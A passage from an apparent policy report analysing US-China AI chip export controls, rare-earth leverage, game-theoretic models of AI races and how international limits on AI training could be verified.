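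BIS issued a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences for the most advanced chips (Reuters, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*; AP, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). BIS thinks traders are more likely to divert chips to China from these countries. A separate licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Both the Emirates and Singapore belong to Pax Silica.

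The other main part of the rule applies worldwide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how it works:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, or firms from other restricted countries, more than a set amount of computing power.
- The limit also covers several linked data centres that share work, and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country.
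- The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting chips to a Chinese customer above the limit, it needs permission at that point.
- Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, which takes them to mid-February 2027.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this with about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates it with about 750 of the older H100 or H200 chips. The two figures agree if one newer chip counts for a little more than two older ones. The limit is low compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of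 2025, which is nearly 900 times as high.

The rule has both of the effects Farrell and Newman describe. It lets Washington cut off a data centre, and it requires suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customers and who owns them. American companies do not need a licence in the five named countries if they report every month what they shipped, how powerful it was and who will use it.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and an abuse of national security arguments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Two weeks later, the ministry announced that exporters of certain legged robots and their parts would need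 licences from 29 December. It gave reasons much like the American ones, saying that the robots have military uses and that such controls are common international practice, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026).

Each government regards its own controls as ordinary security policy and the other's as coercion. This would complicate a safety agreement. If one state halted chip deliveries to the other after a breach, it would call the move enforcement, and the other would probably call it an attack.

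### Could a cut-off enforce a safety rule?

No court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI, but a supplier could punish a breach by stopping deliveries. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer similarly restricted trade with countries that had not joined it.

The nearest thing to a test in AI is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted countries into tiers and offered large quantities of chips, and the most advanced models, to buyers "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law firm's summary. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. It argued in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era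 Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it. We don't know whether the offer would have changed how foreign developers behave, but the repeal shows that conditions one president attaches to chips may not last into the next administration.

The November rule has many of the provisions that a safety rule would need. It sets a limit measured in compute, makes suppliers identify the customer and lets officials withdraw permission after delivery. It also distinguishes between uses, exempting computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos. But the rule is triggered by the customer's nationality, so a Chinese hospital needs a licensed supplier to rent 1,000 H100s, while an American developer that trains a dangerous model in Texas is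 unaffected. Officials could keep the same provisions and change the trigger, for example to a failure to test a model before release.

A threat to stop deliveries only works on a buyer who receives them. The United States already bans sales of its best chips to China, so it has little left to withhold apart from limited shipments of the older H200, which it allows under licence. For a cutoff to punish China for breaking a safety rule, Washington would first have to sell China more chips while China followed the rule. Trump has suggested that Blackwell sales might be possible in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He did not link the idea to safety.

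Cutting off chip supplies may come too late to stop a developer from breaking the rule, because training the model may take only a few months and the chips it already has will keep working. Access to rented compute can end sooner, since an operator can close a customer's account within hours. If the Institute for Progress is right about the quarter, rented compute is probably the largest part of China's supply that the United States could switch off quickly. Restricting it now gives Washington more security in the short term, but leaves it unable to threaten to withdraw that access later.

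The hardest problem is that the target may have a choke point of its own. This mutual dependence can deter both a breach and the punishment for it. If the United States cut off chips after a Chinese breach, China could cut off rare earths in return, and fear of that reply might stop Washington from acting. The United States suspended the ownership rule after China's controls of October 2025, which suggests that the fear is realistic.

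A threat to cut off supplies is therefore most credible against countries that control no important input themselves, but few of these countries host developers of the most advanced AI. Between the two main rivals, such a threat could at most support an agreement that both already wanted to keep.

### How quickly leverage wears out

A country whose supplies have been cut off once has good reason to prepare for it to happen again. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, set a common target of reducing dependence on any single supplier of rare earths and permanent magnets outside the group and its partners to below 60% by 2030, and to 50% "as soon as possible". The text does not name a supplier, but China fits the description.

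Invented numbers can illustrate what such a target achieves. Suppose a bloc uses 100 units of a mineral a month, holds 180 in stock and has no substitute. If a rival stops its deliveries and other suppliers continue at their usual rate, the stock only has to replace what the rival used to send. The number of months it lasts is 180 divided by the number of units the rival used to deliver each month.

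| Units from the rival each month | How long the stock lasts | Supply once the stock is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 months | 10% of normal |
| 60 | 3 months | 40% of normal |
| 50 | 3.6 months | 50% of normal |

Cutting dependence from 90 units to 60 gives the bloc only one extra month, which it could also gain by adding 90 units to its stock. The larger benefit comes after the stock runs out, when its factories have 40% of their normal supply instead of 10%. That may be enough for hospitals and the armed forces, but not for car makers.

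The rival loses sales of 180 units before the bloc runs short, whatever the bloc's level of dependence (90 a month for 2 months, 60 for 3, or 50 for 3.6), because the stockpile holds 180 units. A bigger stockpile therefore makes a threat more expensive to carry out. Lower dependence makes the threat slower to take effect and less damaging. A bloc at 50% dependence would still lose half its supply in a long dispute, so a rival prepared to wait keeps considerable power.

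In practice, a government would ration from the first day to make its stock last longer. An average can also hide total dependence on one supplier for a single element. A bloc that bought half of its rare earths elsewhere but all of its dysprosium from China would still be as exposed as before in anything that needs dysprosium.

The G7 leaders also promised to build up stockpiles, and counted 195 mineral projects worth €64 billion since the start of 2026. They are considering price floors and subsidies. New refineries need protection of this kind because Chinese suppliers could undercut them whenever Beijing relaxes its controls. The alliance meant to coordinate these measures is non-binding.

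The trade figures so far are ambiguous. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, according to the German investor page *US-China-Handelsfrieden*, which cites the Critical Minerals Journal. Only 9.6% went to the United States, the lowest share in the series, while the rest of the world bought more from China than ever. American buyers may be finding other sources, as US defence contractors will have to when a ban on Chinese magnets takes effect for them in January 2027. But Chinese licensing could also explain the low US share, by holding back deliveries.

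China also has ways to slow the search for alternatives. Its suspended controls cover some of the equipment and know-how for processing rare earths, which other countries would need to build refineries. On 30 November a group of US agencies warned that Beijing was trying to stop American companies from diversifying their suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the warning was based on six Chinese decrees issued since April, which expose foreign firms to penalties for following American law. The agencies expected China to call the decrees routine.

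The evidence from chips supports the claim about self-sufficiency less well than the evidence from minerals does. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Nvidia, which had sales at stake, lobbied against the November rule and argued that it would backfire on the United States. Four years of controls have given Huawei a protected market, but its output is still far below Nvidia's, and Chinese developers have mostly responded by renting or smuggling American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher whom Singh quotes, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the controls had serious gaps, and China's leading developers still depend on American technology.

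Leverage therefore wears out with use, but this takes years. If the two governments signed an agreement in 2027, they could rely on both choke points for some time, but they could not count on them lasting into the late 2030s.

### Safety in the same package as tariffs

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a two-month extension of the truce (Reuters, *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods*, 2026). Combining subjects can make a deal possible. If one side wants safety commitments and the other wants chips or lower tariffs, each can trade something it values less for what it wants. George Chen, a consultant, thinks that progress on an easy subject such as farm trade could build trust for harder ones (interviewed in Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes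 linger*, 2026).

A dispute over one part of the package could undo the rest. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, with a rate of 20% for China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond. If the truce lapsed in January, a government that wanted to show anger quickly might cancel a meeting on AI, because that would cost its exporters nothing.

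By the end of November, China had not withheld cooperation on AI safety over the chip dispute. The American chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had both said that it violated what the two leaders had agreed. But the Chinese account of the meeting left out the dispute and called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Head Topics. Neither side has yet had to give anything up in the safety dialogue, however. Agreement to a limit on training runs would be more tempting to withhold.

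Trade diplomacy can also hold back security policy. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. On the day of the November rule, he told reporters that it made little sense to insult China just before arriving there. A president who treated a breach of a safety rule the same way would delay the penalty until after the next summit.

Some of this risk depends on how negotiators write the link. An agreement could specify one trade penalty for one kind of breach, such as halting chip deliveries if a developer exceeds an agreed training limit, and require both sides to keep that penalty out of tariff disputes. A government could still break that promise, but doing so would violate the safety agreement itself. The September package gives the AI dialogue no such protection, and the truce announced with it runs for two months at a time.

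## When rival blocs gain from a safety agreement

How much enforcement a safety agreement needs depends on what a bloc could gain by breaking it. If each bloc would be worse off racing ahead alone than under mutual restraint, both will want to keep the agreement as long as they trust each other. If either would be better off racing ahead alone, trust is not enough. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard example of each situation.

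### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes home with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Whatever one suspect does, the other gets a lighter sentence by betraying him, yet both get lighter sentences if they both stay silent than if they both betray each other.

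For AI, restraint means keeping a shared safety rule, such as a limit on training runs, and racing means ignoring it. With invented payoffs, the two games differ in a single number:

| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| Restraining while the other races | 0 | 0 |
| Racing while the other restrains | 3 | 5 |

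In the stag hunt, each bloc does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If it expects restraint, its payoff is 4 for restraint and 3 for racing. If it expects racing, its payoff is 2 for racing and 0 for restraint. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, because neither bloc can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

Whether the blocs both restrain themselves or both race depends on trust. If a bloc thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p, it can expect 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4p is at least 2 + p, so p has to be at least 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to comply will race, even if both governments would prefer mutual restraint.

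The more blocs there are, the more likely each must be to keep the rule. Suppose a rule works only if all n blocs keep it, and each keeps it independently with probability q. The chance that all the other blocs keep it is q^(n−1), which must be at least 2/3. So q must be at least about 0.67 for two blocs, 0.82 for three and 0.90 for five.

The number of blocs, n, is small because only those that can build the most advanced AI count here. Coalitions could keep n small if their leaders could commit every member to a rule.

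### When racing alone pays best

In the dilemma, each bloc does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each. A promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty might. If a bloc that races alone loses 4 when its rival catches it, and the probability of detection is d, racing alone is worth 5 − 4d. When d is 25%, that equals 4, the value of mutual restraint.

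A 25% chance of detection is the minimum needed to deter racing, and it deters only a bloc that is certain its rival will comply. If both race, neither can punish the other, so mutual racing is still worth 2 to each. At 50% detection, racing alone is worth 3, the same as in the stag hunt, so each bloc again has to think the other at least two-thirds likely to comply before it will comply itself. Certain detection lowers that threshold only to 40%. Penalties thus turn the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the blocs still need some trust.

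Repetition is the other remedy. Suppose the blocs face the same choice round after round, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A bloc that breaks the agreement gains 1 at once (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). If it values each round at w times the one before, the later losses add up to 2w/(1 − w). They equal the gain when w is 1/3 and outweigh it when w is higher.

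That weight, w, includes the chance that the next round will matter. If both governments think AI is 80% likely to settle their contest before then, w is at most 0.2 and the threat of later punishment is too weak. A known end date is worse still, because nobody can punish a breach in the last round, so both governments race in it. Since they will race in the last round anyway, they have no reason to hold back in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

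### What the race models assume and find

Formal models of AI races use assumptions about how precautions affect speed instead of invented payoffs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that later work often builds on. In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended.

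A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team regards its rival's victory as no better than a disaster. If µ is 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
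| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in these examples, and, more surprisingly, so does more information. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble than one that knows nothing about its position. When everyone's capability is public, the leader always wins, but only by cutting its precautions until the runner-up has no reason to compete. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80%. In some cases, such as when enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer than private information.

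Forming blocs may therefore do little for safety. It reduces the number of independent competitors but may make those that remain more hostile. In the table, moving from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two with an enmity of 1 lowers the risk only from 45% to 42% when capabilities are public.

The result about information does not necessarily count against inspections, because the teams Armstrong and colleagues describe have no agreement to keep and can use information only to decide how hard to race. In a stag hunt, each side also needs to know whether the other is complying. Inspectors who could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing how good the model was, would provide that information and withhold most of the dangerous kind.

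*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the race as unfolding over time. Two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, either can wait or deploy a version of it, and a more powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that waits until it has fully mastered the technology can deploy it safely, if its rival has not already ended the race.

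In this model, the most dangerous state is often a laggard that is close enough to win by taking a risk. It takes that risk if enmity is high and its less advanced technology has a decent chance of success. If it catches up, it becomes more cautious because it can get the same performance more safely. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits. This suggests that chip controls are safest if they leave a rival too far behind to take the risk, and riskiest if they leave it just behind. China, which has a small share of the world's compute but some of its most widely used open models, could be just behind.

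*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the same tendency in an experimental game. Its payoffs also illustrate a third possibility, which game theorists call deadlock. Two players who always choose the unsafe option earn 68 each before any accident, while two who always play safe earn 59 each. Each unsafe player then risks losing everything, so the expected total is 68 × (1 − risk). Mutual safety is worth more only if the risk exceeds about 13%. Below that, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual safety, so neither has a reason to agree to safety rules.

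Safer technology doesn't always help either. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states deploy the most powerful version of the technology they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above 20%, both can hold back until the laggard catches up, and then deploy only a weaker, safer version. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would start taking risks they had previously avoided. A larger improvement would make everyone safer again. Lower enmity never increases the risk in the model, so Stafford and colleagues warn outsiders against simply trying to widen or narrow the gap between great powers, and suggest that building trust may work better.

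### How large the shared danger has to be

Recent papers ask when a state would restrain itself out of self-interest. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, reduce the question to one comparison. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A, the second gets B, and if either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. A country at the baseline pace has a probability x of beating one that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

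(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a stag hunt, which they call a coordination game, if c is larger.

Suppose, for illustration, that coming first is worth 100 (A), coming second is worth 40 (B), and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, so its expected gain is 20% of the 60-point gap, or 12. If the shared cost is 10, the countries are in a dilemma, and if it is 15, they are in a stag hunt. Restraint makes sense once the shared cost exceeds the extra gain that a country expects from hurrying, even if the cost is less than the whole prize of 100.

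Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, each with a chance that AGI arrives and ends it. In one example, the shared cost is 10 and two countries each stick to one pace. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, restraint is stable as long as the baseline pace earns about 0.2 more per round than accelerating until AGI arrives. The baseline pace has to earn 2 more at a 50% chance and 18 more at 90%. Repetition therefore helps much less once both sides think AGI is near.

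Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost every cognitive task. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers, and measure the cost of catastrophe against a safe win worth 1. Their formulas give the following thresholds for two evenly matched states:

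| Assumptions | Both race if the catastrophe costs less than | Both pause regardless of the other if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything, and the stronger side nearly always wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but chance plays a larger part | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The winner's advantage is 30% smaller, and the stronger side nearly always wins | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state pauses only if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt. Unequal states may behave differently. In the first row's setting, a front-runner with an 88% chance of winning if both follow the same policy would pause at any cost above about 1.4, even if its rival raced. The rival would keep racing until the cost reached about 3.6, because it would have little chance of winning without cutting corners.

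The paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes a pause look more attractive than it would really be. In its formulas, when both states "pause", one of them still achieves superintelligence, without any risk. This is closer to careful development than to a halt, which would also delay the benefits. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

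Other researchers have argued for years about which game fits. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman describe a race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", their name for the stag hunt, because the race is so dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in a state's own interest, and add that it makes rivals more likely to race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It measures a state's security as its AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. But that formula leaves out the harm a disaster would cause, so it could hardly have produced a stag hunt.

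In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) shows how much such choices matter. He begins with a dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike all make the rivalry worse. The two countries can cooperate, by limiting the spread of dangerous AI, only when he adds the cumulative danger of misuse and loss of control.

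The game can also differ from one rule to another. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models make strategic choices, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and standard-setting to games in which all players want to agree but may prefer different standards. On that reading, two blocs could agree on a common test method and still face a prisoner's dilemma over limits on development.

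### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If governments can't trust each other's promises, they might deter racing by threatening to attack their rivals' most important AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state has cause for alarm whether its rival loses control of a superintelligence or uses it to dominate. The state would therefore sabotage the project first, perhaps by covertly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme, by bombing a data centre. Because every state expects this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance.

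Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. They want to make it more stable by telling rivals in advance how a conflict would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting others see into them. Their strategy combines deterrence with economic and military competition and with keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists.

MAIM is attractive because it needs neither a treaty nor goodwill. In the dilemma above, a 20% chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter a lone racer if sabotage would leave it with nothing. But the racer also has to believe the other state would attack. Suppose a state left behind gets 0, a successful attack restores it to 2, and a war leaves it at -10. It would attack only if it put the chance of war below one in six.

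Mazarr of RAND doubts that a threat to attack a rival's AI sites is credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, because AI is likely to improve in many small steps with no obvious threshold. If a state reached superintelligence before it was attacked, it could prevent the attack. Each side would also watch the other so nervously that a mistake could start a war.

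Mazarr also thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards. Nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first. The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues mention also give their argument little support, because neither led to an attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s.

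Mazarr suggests instead that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other's progress closely, avoid falling far behind and, above all, make their societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. Such resilience would protect a country from many cross-border harms, and it requires no one else's consent. It would protect less well against a loss of control on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

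Sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement because it needs much of the same information. A government has to know what is happening in its rival's data centres and what level of progress would justify an attack, and the rival has to know that level too. Two governments that could settle those questions would have much of what they need to agree on a limit to development, without the risk of war. The threat of sabotage might still be useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement, because both sides would have defined what counts as a breach.

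### Which game leaders believe they are in

Governments act on the game they think they are playing, and there is little evidence about which game that is. Mazarr writes that American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead and can stay there. He adds that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which the spread of AI through the economy and the popularity of open models matter as much as having the best system. If that is right, neither government expects a single decisive moment. That makes repeated cooperation more plausible, but neither government may see a danger large enough to justify restraint. The game they think they are playing could then be closer to deadlock than to either of the better-known games.

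Investment theory predicts that an actor facing great uncertainty will wait, yet the United States and China are accelerating while acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains this as a contest in which each fears that the other will move first. Faster spending alone doesn't establish that explanation, since a government would also speed up if it simply wanted the economic benefits.

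Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, an American executive order on AI safety and the creation of safety institutes in several countries. But most of the government measures date from 2023 and 2024. In 2026 the official who runs Pax Silica urged governments not to see AI mainly as something to restrict. The same year, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Public concern about risk has probably grown faster than any government's willingness to give something up.

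Trust is harder to achieve when governments are unsure which game they are playing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 75% chance that racing alone is worth 3 and a 25% chance that it is worth 5. The average is 3.5, so the government will restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to do the same, compared with 67% in a pure stag hunt. Each government's beliefs about how the other sees the game also matter. If Beijing thinks there is only a 60% chance that Washington sees a stag hunt, and that Washington will otherwise race, Beijing will race too. Abraham and colleagues therefore say that the two sides must agree on the size of the danger, and that each must know the other sees it and have some way of checking what the other does.

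A serious accident could quickly make racing seem more dangerous to both governments, especially if both investigated it and reached the same conclusion. Each would then know that the other had seen the same evidence. But if people blamed the accident on one developer's carelessness, that developer's rivals might conclude only that they could race more safely.

Governments could also make winning matter less. In the example with a first prize of 100 and a shared cost of 10, raising the payoff for coming second from 40 to 60 cuts the gain from accelerating from 12 to 8 and turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. Guaranteeing the runner-up access to chips, medicines or AI services would have this effect. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies such a bargain, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Each country complies because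 it gains more from the exchange than from a race, though whether the pact works depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. Current chip controls have the opposite effect, because a country that expects to be cut off from its rival's technology has more reason to want to be first.

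## Why agreements are hard to check and hard to sign

A government willing to limit its AI development still needs to know whether its rival is doing the same. To check, it must know what happens inside the rival's data centres, which spying is unlikely to reveal reliably. Verification is therefore the biggest obstacle to agreement. Even if both sides could check a rule, they might not sign it, because they mean different things by safety, firms hold much of the relevant knowledge, and restraint is unpopular at home.

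Two studies cover verification in detail. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, examine how a state could check compliance with rules on large AI projects. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, ask which kinds of agreement states could verify, now or after several years of work. The studies are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is an author of both.

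### What a checker has to establish

According to Baker and colleagues, a state that wants to confirm a rival's compliance has to establish four things:

- The rival's developers really did the work they declared.
- That work obeys the rule.
- The known data centres did no other large job on the side.
- There are no large hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of the four. If inspectors catch 90% of false declarations but find only 20% of hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data centre and face a 20% risk of being caught. That is below the 25% needed to deter a lone racer in the earlier example. A second, independent method that also finds 20% of hidden sites would raise that risk to 36%, whereas better checks on declarations would not raise it.

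Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller ones would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even home computers.

### Five ways to check

**Counting and locating chips.** Inspectors could track AI chips from the factory to the scrapyard by checking the location and owner of each chip in a random sample. This would show whether large numbers had gone to an undeclared site, but not what registered chips compute. Inspectors would also struggle to track chips sold before the counting began, including those already smuggled. Harack and colleagues add that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as AI chips, so a strict agreement might have to cover them or limit what they can do. The method needs little new technology, but governments would have to build a register and trace the chips already sold.

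**Observing construction and power use.** States can already use satellites, including those with infrared cameras, to spot large data centres without the host's permission, and suppliers' records can help. But they may miss a site that is underground, under water or disguised as another kind of building, and they will find it harder to track a training run spread over many small sites. They also cannot tell from outside what a data centre is computing.

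Power meters inside the data centre would reveal more. If the chips draw more electricity than the declared work requires, or the work takes suspiciously long, the operator may be running something else. But nobody has yet found a reliable way to estimate computation from power readings, and precise readings might require a sensor for every chip, which could mean millions of sensors. Using fewer would leave a larger margin of error, which matters more as data centres grow. In a country with a million AI chips, a 2% error could hide the work of 20,000.

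**Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors can count the chips, examine the cabling and look for signs of tampering. Visits during construction can rule out hidden rooms, and tamper-evident cameras can monitor the site between visits. Nuclear inspectors already use both techniques, so inspections could start fairly soon if the host agreed. But inspectors can only visit sites they know about, and they can't tell what software is running by looking at the chips.

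A limit on training depends most on confirming what the chips computed, which is also the verification method least ready for use. Researchers have proposed three ways to do it. The chips could sign a record of which code and data produced a model. Devices attached to the network could record a sample of what the chips send each other. Or checkers could re-run random segments of the training and see whether they get roughly the same result.

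All three raise the problem of how to examine a model without stealing it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rivals build and guard together. The developer's equipment would first produce a "cryptographic commitment", a short string calculated from the code and data. The string reveals nothing about them, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them. Later the developer would send the real code and data, encrypted, to the neutral centre. Computers there would confirm that they match the string, run the agreed tests and release only the result, which could be just a pass or a fail.

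Some of the technology needed to check an agreement already exists. Nvidia and other chipmakers offer "confidential computing", which lets several parties run a program on their combined data without seeing one another's. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test AI systems confidentially. Checking a hostile state's systems is much harder, because the state may control the building, the staff and perhaps the chip factory. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such technologies from Intel and AMD. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired, and Baker's team estimates that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

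Both teams therefore see advantages in separate devices that the two sides can design and examine together, but they differ over how quickly these could be ready. Harack and colleagues think that some might take only several months of concentrated effort, though they say the cost and time of a large network-based system are unknown. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips. The more cautious estimate seems safer, since few people were working on these problems in early 2025 and one of the main lines of research had received $4.1 million in grants the year before.

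**Protecting whistleblowers.** Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. An agreement could let employees see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and report violations anonymously for a reward. Employees could in principle expose any sort of cheating, including attempts to fool the sensors. Baker and colleagues consider this the option closest to ready because it needs no new equipment.

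It is hard to judge how reliably whistleblowers would expose violations. A government could restrict the forbidden work to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and AI that automates engineering will reduce the number of people who need to know. Whistleblowers would also need protection from their own state, and a reward offered abroad is of little use to someone who cannot leave the country.

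Harack and colleagues combine such judgements into an overall assessment of several agreements:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
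| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Data centres can be checked only if governments spend heavily on verification before they know whether they will sign an agreement. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026), a later article for Lawfare, that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. For limits on training, this remains a forecast until someone has tested the tools against a state determined to evade them.

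### Why a fixed limit on compute wears out

The amount of compute needed for a given capability falls as programmers find better algorithms. An agreement might limit a developer to what 8,000 chips can do in three months, because a dangerous model needs that much. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, 1,000 chips will be enough three years later. The developer could then train the dangerous model with an eighth of its legal allowance. With the full allowance, it could train a model that would have needed 64,000 chips when the governments signed.

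Cheating also becomes easier to hide, because a secret site needs fewer chips and less electricity. Chipmakers produce more and faster chips each year, so the same margin of error hides more computing power.

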